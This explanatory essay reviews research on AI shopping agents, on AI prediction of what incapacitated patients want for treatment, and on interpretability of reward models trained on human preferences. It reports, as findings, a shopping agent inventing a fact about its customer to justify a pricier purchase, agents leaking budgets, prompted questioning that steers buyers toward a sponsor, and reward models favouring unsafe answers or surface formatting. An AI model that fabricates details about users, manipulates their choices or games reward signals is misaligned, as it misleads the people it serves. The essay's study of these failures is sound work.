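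The study suggests that if sellers set personal prices from such estimates, the poorest customer would be the most likely to face a price she could not afford, because her maximum was overestimated by the largest proportion in all three versions. The cheapest headphones in the shop cost $49.99, which probably pushed the lowest estimates up. A secret budget would protect the richest customer best, by making her look far less willing to pay than she was. The study did not measure what anyone bought or paid, so it cannot show that some consumers got worse deals.

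In one printed conversation, an agent made up a detail about its customer, a student. Her description mentions long study sessions and says that every dollar matters. The agent told the seller that she studied for six to eight hours at a time, then used that invented figure as a reason to consider a pair costing $89.99.

Every agent in the study ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the customers were fictional. Only the agents with a numeric budget were told to keep anything secret, so the experiment does not show how agents with a verbal description would respond to the same instruction. Alavi and Nozari nevertheless argue that no instruction to the agent can stop the leak.

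More direct evidence that some customers do worse comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a small market with real goods. Claude interviewed employees about which belongings they might trade, and agents then negotiated on their behalf. The 69 participants had $100 each. Those with stronger models got better prices, and those with weaker models did not notice that they were losing out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*.

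### Asking before buying

An agent could ask the user about a trade-off instead of guessing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simple rule in which the agent rates how much the request leaves unspecified, from 0 to 1, and must ask for details if the rating reaches a set threshold.

Shoppers often cannot answer an agent's questions about what they want. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every one of them needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Examples led to a stated preference in 85% of the cases where people asked for them, and explanations in 75%. The researchers then tested five models on simulated shoppers who, like these people, knew only some of their preferences at first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when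 it received all the preferences at the start, but only 28% of the time when it had to draw them out in five turns of conversation. No model exceeded 56% in any product category in these conversations.

The questions an agent asks can also favour a seller. In a simulation reported in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one model questioned the shopper and a second, which was not told who the sponsor was, made the recommendation. With neutral questions, the second model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. This rose to 70% when Li told the first model to ask about the sponsor's best feature and leave out the rival's. Telling the first model only that the platform would profit from a sale had no effect.

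Asking for approval just before payment is a weaker check. According to InternetUA, ChatGPT Wallet shows the user the seller, items, total and card before they confirm. This can stop a plainly wrong order, but in the headphone example, either pair would probably look acceptable to a user who had not seen the other.

### Stating limits and keeping reasons

Agents can follow a numeric limit well. Li's recommenders stayed within the budget in all 40 cases, regardless of the questions. But a limit only excludes products, and a cap of $120 would exclude neither pair of headphones. A shopper could instead state how much more they would pay for a higher rating, such as $20 for an extra 0.2 stars, though none of these experiments tested that.

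Agents respond strongly, and sometimes too strongly, to priorities stated in words. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and prioritise price, a 10% discount raised GPT-4.1's odds of choosing a product by 165%, compared with about 18% without those instructions. The shop's endorsement mattered much less, but some position bias remained. In Cherep and colleagues' tests, telling an agent that the user distrusted experts nearly eliminated the effect of nudges. Saying that the user was on a tight budget made price override almost everything else, so an agent may neglect a customer's other concerns if the customer mentions only one. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* found that criteria stated by the user protected rankings from slanted product descriptions better than standard defences against attacks did.

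A record of an agent's reasons could help a customer find a wrong assumption or establish who is liable for an unwanted purchase, but it does not make the choice sound. Allouah and colleagues required agents to explain their choice and list their assumptions before buying, and told them to ignore product position. The position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did not change reliably. With Gemini, the advantage for products in the top row shrank but did not disappear.

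A record can also look convincing when the questions were slanted. In Li's study, an AI judge checked 20 recommendations made after slanted questions. It rated all 20 as consistent with the shopper's answers, although five were clearly worse for the shopper than the best available choice. The judge also found that all 20 questions had left out the main trade-off. A useful record would therefore include the questions and the rejected products as well as the reasons. These studies did not test whether reading such a record would help real shoppers catch more unwanted purchases before paying.

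## Should a predicted preference guide the treatment of a patient who cannot speak?

An unconscious patient cannot object to a wrong guess about her wishes, and she may never find out that anyone made one. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman in intensive care with respiratory failure and sepsis. She has spent almost a week on a ventilator, she has some brain damage, and her kidneys are about to fail. Her children must soon decide whether she should have dialysis, and perhaps later a feeding tube. They try to recall conversations from which they could learn what she would want.

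Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide for themselves when a key decision is due. In many countries, their surrogates are supposed to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the question of what the patient would decide in the present circumstances if she were able to, and the moral claim that the surrogate ought to make the same decision, even if he would prefer another.

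If a patient has written an advance directive, a document that sets out her wishes for future treatment, her surrogate and doctors should normally follow it. If she has left no clear instructions, they use substituted judgment, which means inferring her wishes from her values, her past choices and things she has said. If they know nothing about her, they follow the best interest standard and choose whatever would benefit her most.

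Most of the difficulty lies in inferring what the patient would want. Many people never write a directive, and those who do often write one too vague for the decision at hand. Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged their relatives' wishes in about a third of cases. Surrogates also often feel stress, guilt and doubt about their decisions.

### From surveys to personal records

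In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model, the Patient Preference Predictor, to help infer an incapacitated patient's wishes. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various imagined situations, and about their age, religion, education, health, attitudes and experiences. The model would use correlations among the answers to estimate what the patient would want. Critics objected that a prediction based on people who resemble the patient ignores her own reasons, even if it is correct.

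Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), including Rid and Wendler, responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a predictor built from the patient's own data. Developers would fine-tune a language model (train it further) on material such as her emails, blog posts and medical records. She could also answer questions about hypothetical treatments during routine care, and say how much weight each source should get. Doctors and relatives could then question the resulting digital twin about her treatment.

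The personalised version is still mostly a proposal. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a defence published in April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that they are working on a detailed prototype but have not yet finished and formally tested it.

### The Swiss resuscitation test

The best available test comes from Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used data on 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a large European survey of older adults, and tried to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained three models:

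- The simple model used demographic facts, such as age, sex and number of children.
- The clinical model also used information that a hospital's electronic records would probably contain, such as illnesses and vaccinations.
- The personalised model added people's values and dispositions, such as how much they minded being a burden, how often they prayed and how lonely they felt.

The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest. The highest average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' answers better than their partners did. A doctor and an AI researcher discuss the paper in the Code & Cure podcast *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones* and give approximate figures. About 800 participants had a partner in the study, and the partners were right about 58% of the time. The simple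 model scored above 60% and the personalised one above 70%. Medical history and personal values together therefore added about ten points at most, and age and sex remained the strongest predictors.

These scores look less impressive when compared with always guessing that people want CPR. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,430 people from the same survey and found that 58.6% wanted CPR, so that guess would have been right about 59% of the time. The best model improved on this by about 12 percentage points, while the partners did no better than the guess.

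The partners may also have known more than their score suggests. Many said they did not know what the other person wanted, and if such answers count as errors, a partner who admits to being unsure scores worse than one who guesses at random. The podcast's hosts wondered whether the couples had ever talked about resuscitation, since a single conversation might have improved the partners' accuracy more than any model could. The best model was only slightly more accurate than the surrogates in the systematic review, who were right about two-thirds of the time.

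Tests with language models are smaller. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 received examples of a patient's choices between two cancer treatments and predicted the same patient's further choices. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people to train an AI agent to represent them in decisions about future care, and reported 86.7% agreement with the agent. The sample is too small to show how well the agent would work for other people. If 13 out of 15 people (also 86.7%) agree with something, the rate in the wider population could plausibly be between about 62% and 96%. People may also agree with a reasonable-sounding answer that they would not have given themselves.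 The study is better evidence that some people are willing to train such an agent than that the agent could replace a well-informed relative.

### Answers to imagined emergencies

All these tests compare predictions with answers to hypothetical questions. In the Swiss survey, people imagined a cardiac or respiratory arrest and said whether they would want resuscitation, but the question did not specify their health at the time. Vilpert and colleagues suggest that many respondents pictured themselves in their current, fairly good health. When other surveys specify terminal cancer or advanced dementia, most people say they would refuse CPR.

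A patient's preference about one treatment may also be a poor guide to their preference about another. In the same Swiss survey, 92.2% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging measures if they were very unlikely to regain their mental capacity. Many must therefore have wanted resuscitation but not prolonged treatment afterwards. Even with a correct prediction that the woman in intensive care would have wanted CPR, her children would not know whether she would want dialysis now.

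Some of the answers may rest on a misunderstanding of how often CPR works. The survey also asked how likely a 70-year-old given CPR outside hospital is to survive and be discharged. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* reports that people who overestimated the chance were more likely to want CPR. Optimism may explain both the estimate and the wish, so correcting the estimate would not necessarily change the wish. But a model trained on the survey learns stated preferences, including misinformed ones, while substituted judgment seems to require something closer to a considered preference. A surrogate could ask a doctor about the odds and then consider what the patient would have made of them.

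*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. Such changes can make a relative's judgment or an old directive inaccurate, as well as a model's prediction.

Researchers can't easily check a prediction against a real patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues explain in their 2026 defence that nobody can ask a patient who has lost capacity or died, and that illness may have changed the views of one who recovers. They propose testing relatives and models on the same hypothetical questions, and also studying people who are close to losing capacity. The comparison would be fair, but it would only measure how well each predicts what people say before they lose capacity.

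### When the group average is wrong about the patient

In the Swiss figures, other things being equal, women were 11.2 percentage points less likely than men to want CPR. People aged 75 or over were 20.4 points less likely to want it than people aged 58 to 64, and those without a partner were 8.2 points less likely than those with one. A demographic model that added these differences together could rate a woman aged 75 or over without a partner as roughly 40 points less likely to want CPR than a man aged 58 to 64 with one.

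Suppose 40 out of 100 such women want resuscitation. A model that always predicts the more common wish will predict refusal for all 100. It will be right 60% of the time, but wrong about every woman who wants resuscitation. These errors would come from predicting by age, sex and living situation, so more data of the same kind would not remove them.

The model could report a 40% probability that the patient would want resuscitation instead of a plain "no", but somebody still has to decide how high the probability must be to resuscitate. As with treating a possible heart attack, the right threshold depends on how much worse it is to let someone die who wanted resuscitation than to resuscitate someone who did not. An accuracy figure such as 70.6% gives both mistakes equal weight, so a more accurate model could still make the worse mistake more often.

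A prediction method can have high accuracy simply because nearly everyone agrees. Predicting that every patient would forgo life-prolonging treatment after permanent loss of capacity would have matched 92.2% of the Swiss answers, but it would have been wrong for everyone who wanted the treatment. Vilpert and colleagues found that wanting the treatment was 17.7 percentage points more common among Italian speakers than among German speakers. Only 48 respondents were from the Italian-speaking region, however, so the real difference could be anywhere from 4 to 31 points. A model trained on these data would have few examples of the people whose wishes differ most from the national pattern.

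A personalised predictor is supposed to avoid this by using the patient's own words, but it can do so only if she has left enough of them. Some patients, such as young people hurt in accidents, may never have expressed a preference about treatment, as Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* points out. Without enough personal data, a language model relies on patterns from its general training. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) compared four models on clinical cases, including some with no stated patient preferences, and found that the models' default leanings differed. Two hospitals using different models could therefore attribute different wishes to the same patient.

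Relatives provide some protection against a wrong prediction, since a daughter may notice that it does not sound like her mother. A patient with no family or close friends lacks this protection, but a hospital has most reason to want a predictor for her, because otherwise people who have never met her would decide. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* lists people ageing alone among those its project aims to help. A predictor would be safest for them if they had trained and corrected it themselves while they were well.

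### Can anyone question the prediction?

A surrogate can challenge a prediction more easily if she can see which factors produced it. With a simple formula, she can at least learn that the patient's age, for example, lowered the estimate. A readable model need not be less accurate. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) fitted a weighted sum to people's judgements about how to allocate donor hearts, and the weights show that they cared most about the years of life gained per donor. Language models that were also given participants' written explanations did not predict their choices any better. That study concerned a public policy, though, and people's wishes about their own deaths may be harder to express as a weighted sum.

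A fine-tuned language model is much harder to question. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that fine-tuning spreads the patient's data through the model's parameters, where it mixes with what the model learned from other people. If the model has picked up a correlation between ordering Chinese takeaways, watching horror films and refusing life support, it might predict that a patient who does the first two would refuse life support. Her family would see only a plausible answer, perhaps in a style very like her own, and could easily mistake it for evidence of her views.

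Marchegiani uses this to argue that the predictor is either unnecessary or unhelpful. It is unnecessary if the patient's records contain relevant evidence of her wishes, because her family and doctors should read that evidence themselves. It may even do harm in this case, because fine-tuning strips away the context. A remark that she would rather die than live on a machine means something different if she said it to her doctor last month than if she said it as a joke to a friend ten years ago. The predictor is unhelpful if the records contain no relevant evidence, because its output can then only be a guess based on other people's patterns, which the personalised version was meant to avoid.

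The dilemma is most convincing at the extremes, but much of what people leave behind falls somewhere in between. A woman might have written about her dislike of hospitals, her mother's long dementia and her joy at seeing her grandchildren, without mentioning dialysis. No single message settles whether she would want it, but together they may make one answer more likely, and a model might combine them better than an exhausted son. Marchegiani would reply that the son should see the messages and weigh them himself. An experiment could settle which method gives better answers by showing the messages to some surrogates and a prediction to others.

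The existing evidence on language models does not settle the question. Earp and colleagues cite the digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews, but a guess that ignored the individual would have achieved much of the twins' accuracy. Marchegiani adds that each twin had the whole interview in its prompt, whereas the proposed predictor would depend on fine-tuning. Developers could instead put the patient's most relevant writings in the prompt, but that design would be close to Marchegiani's own proposal.

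She calls that proposal a Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's messages and records for passages relevant to the decision and show them word for word, with their date, source and context. It would separate the passages that support a treatment from those that count against it, and leave the conclusion to the family and doctors, who could disregard a remark they recognized as a joke. But a search can miss a passage or return a misleading selection, and relatives would have to read messages that the patient may never have wanted them to see.

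Critics also object that changing the wording of a question can change a language model's answer. Earp and colleagues accept this, but reply that people are sensitive to wording too, and that developers can test for the problem and reduce it. This is a fair reply, but a doctor can ask a patient's daughter why she changed her mind and judge whether her reason is good.

### Advice, default or decision

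How much an error matters depends on how much authority a hospital gives the prediction. Funer and Hempeler summarise three possible roles described by Rid and Wendler. As a discussion aid, the prediction would be something for the surrogate and doctors to consider. As a "weak default", it would decide the treatment unless the surrogate objected. As a "strong default", it would decide the treatment unless there were compelling reasons to think that it contradicted the patient's values.

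If the prediction is used as a discussion aid, the surrogate still makes the decision and can explain it. If it is a strong default, she has to argue against it, and she can hardly give compelling reasons when nobody can tell her what it is based on. For a patient without a surrogate, even a weak default becomes a strong one because nobody is there to object. Funer and Hempeler also mention a proposal to give an algorithm the authority to decide in such cases. No relative would then have to answer for the decision, and a doctor who had only followed the prediction might not feel responsible either.

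*Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of the field, found that nearly all studies warn against using a predictor to replace the surrogate or doctor. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of Earp's co-authors, told Kusterbeck that surrogates and doctors could give the predictions some weight without following them blindly. But in practice, a prediction meant as advice can end up deciding the treatment. A frightened relative may find it hard to overrule a number that supposedly represents her father's wishes, and a doctor who wants to stop treatment may cite the number when it supports stopping.

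*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) lists this shift of power from families to clinicians among the objections in the literature. It also describes a survey of 1,169 people, in which 78.9% would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% would not. In a study of 26 experienced surrogates, 21 were in favour. Those with doubts worried that hospitals might use predictions to limit expensive treatment, or that the predictions might be biased against minorities. Support for including a predictor does not show that people would accept one as a default.

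Whether a predictor would make surrogates feel better is also uncertain. Supporters hope it would reduce guilt by easing the burden of the decision. A son who follows the prediction might feel that he has done what his mother wanted. But if he goes against it and she dies, he may feel worse than if he had never seen it.

### Is meeting a wish the same as respecting a person?

If a hospital chose a patient's treatment by tossing a coin and happened to pick the one she wanted, it would have satisfied her preference, but few people would say it had respected her autonomy, her right to run her own life. BMJ's *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (2024) argues that respect for autonomy requires more than delivering the right treatment. Other critics add that a decision should rest on reasons the patient would have endorsed. She may also have cared about who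 decides, since some people would rather have a daughter choose for them than a model, even if the model would guess their wishes correctly more often.

According to Funer and Hempeler, Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy takes more than satisfying preferences, but see such respect as a matter of degree. A prediction based on a patient's values would then show her more respect than one that ignored them, though less than following her instructions. The objection is also weaker if predictors have other uses. The BMJ essay suggests that they could honour a patient's identity and ease the strain on her surrogate. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose using them for best-interest decisions too. If getting what she would have wanted is part of what is good for a patient, an accurate prediction is useful evidence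 whether or not it respects her autonomy. All these uses except comforting the surrogate require reasonably accurate predictions.

Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into helping people write advance directives as into predicting their preferences. A directive is better evidence than a prediction because it records a wish that the patient formed. It also has a different moral status because someone who signs one is making a decision about her future treatment, much as someone who signs a will is deciding who gets her house. Even a correct prediction of what she would choose is not a decision she has made.

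The case for directives is strong, but a directive can't help a patient who never wrote one. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that many programmes to encourage planning have had low uptake or led to little reflection, and that predictors may be useful where planning fails. They still give planning priority, because collecting enough personal data for a reliable predictor could take more work than helping the same person write down her wishes, and the written wishes would carry more authority.

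The two approaches could also work together. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion by other researchers to have a predictor fill in a draft directive while the person can still correct it. The Singapore project describes its predictor as a "patient co-pilot" that shows which values lie behind each suggestion and points out inconsistencies. A wrong guess would then do little damage, because the person could correct it. However, people often accept whatever a form already says, and a draft signed without thinking would have the same authority as a deliberate choice. Asking the person for her own answer before showing her the prediction would reduce that risk, and she could discuss any disagreement between the two with her doctor and her family.

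## Can developers see what a preference model has learned?

When a reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, developers cannot tell why from the score alone. The winning answer may be more accurate, or it may just be longer, more polite or better formatted. Tests that use only the model's inputs and outputs can check for suspected causes such as flattery, but they find only the biases that somebody thought to look for. Developers would learn more from a faithful explanation, which identifies the factors that actually produced the output. Researchers look for these factors in the training comparisons, inside the reward model, and in the reactions of people who see what a model has inferred about them.

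### Turning numbers into features

A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few recurring patterns, known as features. For the word "Canada", *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) suggests features such as "country", "North America" and "starts with C". In symbols,

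x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here x is the original list, each d is the pattern for one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the text. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the z values at zero, so a person can inspect four active features instead of a thousand meaningless numbers. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so someone still has to examine the texts in which a feature is active and name it.

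### What seven datasets reward

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this technique to find out what annotators reward without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method has three steps.

The method first converts the two answers being compared into lists of 1,536 numbers, subtracts one list from the other, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when answer B does.

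Second, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times, each with a different sample of pairs. A smaller model then applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description that best matches the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features received a description that matched better than chance. The average correlation was only 0.33, so the descriptions are rough guides.

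Third, the researchers estimate each feature's effect on people's choices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)))

The weight β measures the effect of the feature, and α is a constant. The weight γ measures the effect of ℓ, the difference in length between the answers. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit merely because it makes answers longer. The results are easier to read as changes in how often an answer wins.

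The seven datasets were LMArena (votes by users comparing chatbots), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, a set of Reddit votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. The table shows some of the effects.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
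| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

LMArena's users marked down refusals, while HH-RLHF's annotators marked down answers to requests the model should have refused. Developers often combine several datasets to train one model, so they may be training it on contradictory preferences without knowing it.

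A model also cannot learn a preference about something that never varies between the answers in its dataset. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked annotators to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model that the researchers had prompted for diverse values, and they differed more in content. Developers can check how the answers differ before paying annotators to choose between them.

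The features capture much of what makes choices predictable, but far from everything. On average, they achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, with 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Some annotators in Community Alignment also explained their choices. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair of responses, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

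### Relabelling a thousand votes

In LMArena, the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest usually contained a proper refusal of a toxic request and an unsafe answer that complied. Users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. A reward model trained on these votes picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of the safety questions in the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where guessing would get 25%. Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and retrained the model. It then picked the safe answer 46.2% of the time, and its results on other subjects did not change reliably.

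The relabelled model still failed on more than half of the safety questions, but the experiment shows that a developer can use a named feature to find the votes responsible for a fault. LMArena also ranks chatbots by users' votes, and reversing the same votes changed the ratings of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Reversing a vote overrules the person who cast it. Few people would object if the vote favoured instructions for a crime, but a developer could use the same tool to reverse votes on politics.

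Named features also let developers choose what to personalise. In Community Alignment, annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs to lists, and an estimated 18% favoured paragraphs. Adjusting only this preference for each person improved predictions slightly, by up to 1.1 points after 16 conversations. A chatbot could adapt its formatting to its users without learning to agree with their politics.

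### Compressing choices into written principles

In constitutional AI, developers give a language model a written list of principles, called a constitution, which it uses to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They start with people's choices and look for a short list of principles from which a language model can reconstruct those choices.

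A language model first generates principles that would explain the choice made in each comparison, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. It then uses the language model to judge which answer each principle would favour in each comparison, and keeps the principles that match people's choices most often.

To test whether the method could recover unusual preferences, the researchers reversed all the human choices in a dataset called AlpacaEval. Without a constitution, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices in comparisons not used to write the constitution. On the original choices, GPT-4o did about equally well with and without a constitution, because it already shared most of the annotators' preferences. High agreement in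 such cases is therefore weak evidence that the constitution's principles explain the choices.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking the ten strongest features or principles from each. Of their own 50 features, 43 reliably predicted choices after accounting for the others, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly, and did not include LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, each method produced eight reliable predictors and the principles added more to the features than the reverse, so a developer could reasonably use both.

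Neither method can show why people chose as they did. Community Alignment's annotators seem to dislike sustainability, yet 75% of them described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that the answers mostly brought up sustainability where it was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise the subject even when people ask about it. Findeis and colleagues add that different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well.

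### Reward models built from features

A description of the training data does not fully describe the reward model, because the model can also inherit preferences from its base model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues therefore build interpretable features into the reward model itself, in a design they call SARM (*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, 2025).

They first train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama language model, using the last word or punctuation mark of each sentence, where the model tends to gather information about the whole sentence. They then discard the layers above it. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The score is a weighted sum:

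score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Training on people's comparisons sets the weights and adjusts the layers below the autoencoder, but leaves the autoencoder fixed. Afterwards, GPT-4o labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. A feature labelled "Harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.000877, and one labelled "Ethical considerations" has a weight of +0.000706. At an activation strength of 1,000, the first would subtract about 0.88 from the score and the second would add about 0.71. *IR³* (2026) calls a similar breakdown a "reward scorecard" and uses it to look for features that give bad answers high scores.

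This transparency need not reduce accuracy. The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B, a strong ordinary reward model, and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Two smaller versions scored 62.5 and 64.2, but the comparison included no ordinary open models of their size, so the effect on small models' accuracy is unclear. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the largest model's score fell to 68.4.

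Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control the model through its features. They found the feature most closely associated with safe answers in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. In a second dataset, this raised the scores of safe answers to risky questions and hardly changed those of other answers. The score is a sum, so changing a weight always changes the score wherever the feature is active. The informative result is therefore that this feature was active mainly where the researchers expected. They tested only one feature, and a shift in scores does not show that the model ranked more answers correctly.

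SparseRM (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs less training because it leaves the language model unchanged and uses an existing autoencoder. It selects the 128 features that are active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and the 128 that are active more often in rejected answers. It then measures how strongly the model's internal representation of an answer points in the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small neural network turns the measurements into a score. Developers train less than 1% as many parameters as for the other reward models in the study. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the small network judged correctly with different inputs.

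| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's full representation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| SparseRM's selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

Selecting features barely reduced accuracy, and chatbots trained with SparseRM did slightly better than those trained with the full representation. But random directions, which have no meaning to a person, came within 3 points of that accuracy, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a model's features mean what they seem to mean. SparseRM's scores are also harder to trace than SARM's, because its small network can combine the directions in complicated ways instead of adding them up.

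### Switching features off

In a stronger test, researchers predict which scores should rise and which should fall. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on six existing reward models in *SteerRM*. They generated 500 pairs of answers, each with a formatted version, using features such as headings and bold type, and a plain-text version of the same words. They found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, then set those features to zero while the models scored other answers.

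If the features carry a preference for formatting, switching them off should raise accuracy when the wrong answer is well formatted and the right one is plain. It should lower accuracy when the right answer is better formatted, because the preference then favors the right answer. Switching them off raised average accuracy by 7.3 percentage points in the first case and lowered it by 5.1 in the second. When both answers had the same formatting, accuracy fell by only 1 point.

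The method also worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to the worse answers reduced one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61%, and switching off the features that responded to politeness raised it to 66%. The researchers found these features by changing one thing at a time, so their evidence does not depend on a label.

A feature may have a different role in another model. When Sun and colleagues took the formatting features from one reward model and switched them off in another, called Tulu, accuracy rose by 28 points where formatting had been misleading, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% where the better answer was also better formatted. They suggest that Tulu used the same features to judge whether an answer was clear and well organised.

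### Labels that mislead

An autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually have a language model label them. The texts that activated SARM's "Ethical considerations" feature include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email and the line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." GPT-4o nevertheless reported that the texts showed no clear deviations from the theme. A developer who raised this feature's weight to make a chatbot more ethical might also reward polite closing lines.

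One of the formatting features in Sun and colleagues' study had a label about "key features or attributes of items or concepts". Its strongest examples had little in common except the pairs of asterisks that mark bold type. Someone reading only the label would think the reward model valued informative content, when the feature detected bold text.

*DECODE* (2026) notes that language models are prone to writing unfaithful labels, and that the usual checks on those labels also rely on language models. If both models tend to make the same mistake, the check can confirm it. A model that tends to classify any courteous sentence as being about ethics might write the label above and then approve it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) instead matches features to categories in a labeled dataset, which limits the choice to categories somebody has thought of. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains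 a language model to describe a feature from its internal pattern, without first collecting texts that activate it.

Even a convincing label may describe a pattern that the autoencoder hardly had to learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. The partly random versions scored 0.87 on a standard test of how interpretable features are, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and did equally well on a test of editing a model through its features. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their outputs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. These experiments did not involve reward models, but they suggest that developers should compare any set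 of readable features with those from a partly random autoencoder.

A feature can also predict good answers without tracking the quality of the reasoning. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, found that features separating high-reward from low-reward reasoning mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the others. Without further checks, the researchers could have labelled the features "good reasoning" because they correlated with reward.

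### Showing people the inference

The people whose preferences a model infers may notice errors that its developers cannot. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) put a model's inferences into plain language and let people correct them.

If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, to use their example, people would guess that she wanted small classes, not a name near the start of the alphabet. An ordinary preference model lacks this common sense, so the researchers use a language model to supply a list of plausible reasons, in five stages:

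1. The program draws pairs of options, ranging from similar to very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option.
3. The language model condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions and describes the low and high end of each. One of the ten dimensions for films is emotional depth.
4. The language model judges which option in a pair ranks higher on each dimension, and the Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into scores.
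5. The program finds the direction in the options' numerical representation that best predicts the scores on each dimension.

The preference model then needs only ten weights for each person, one per dimension, instead of 4,096.

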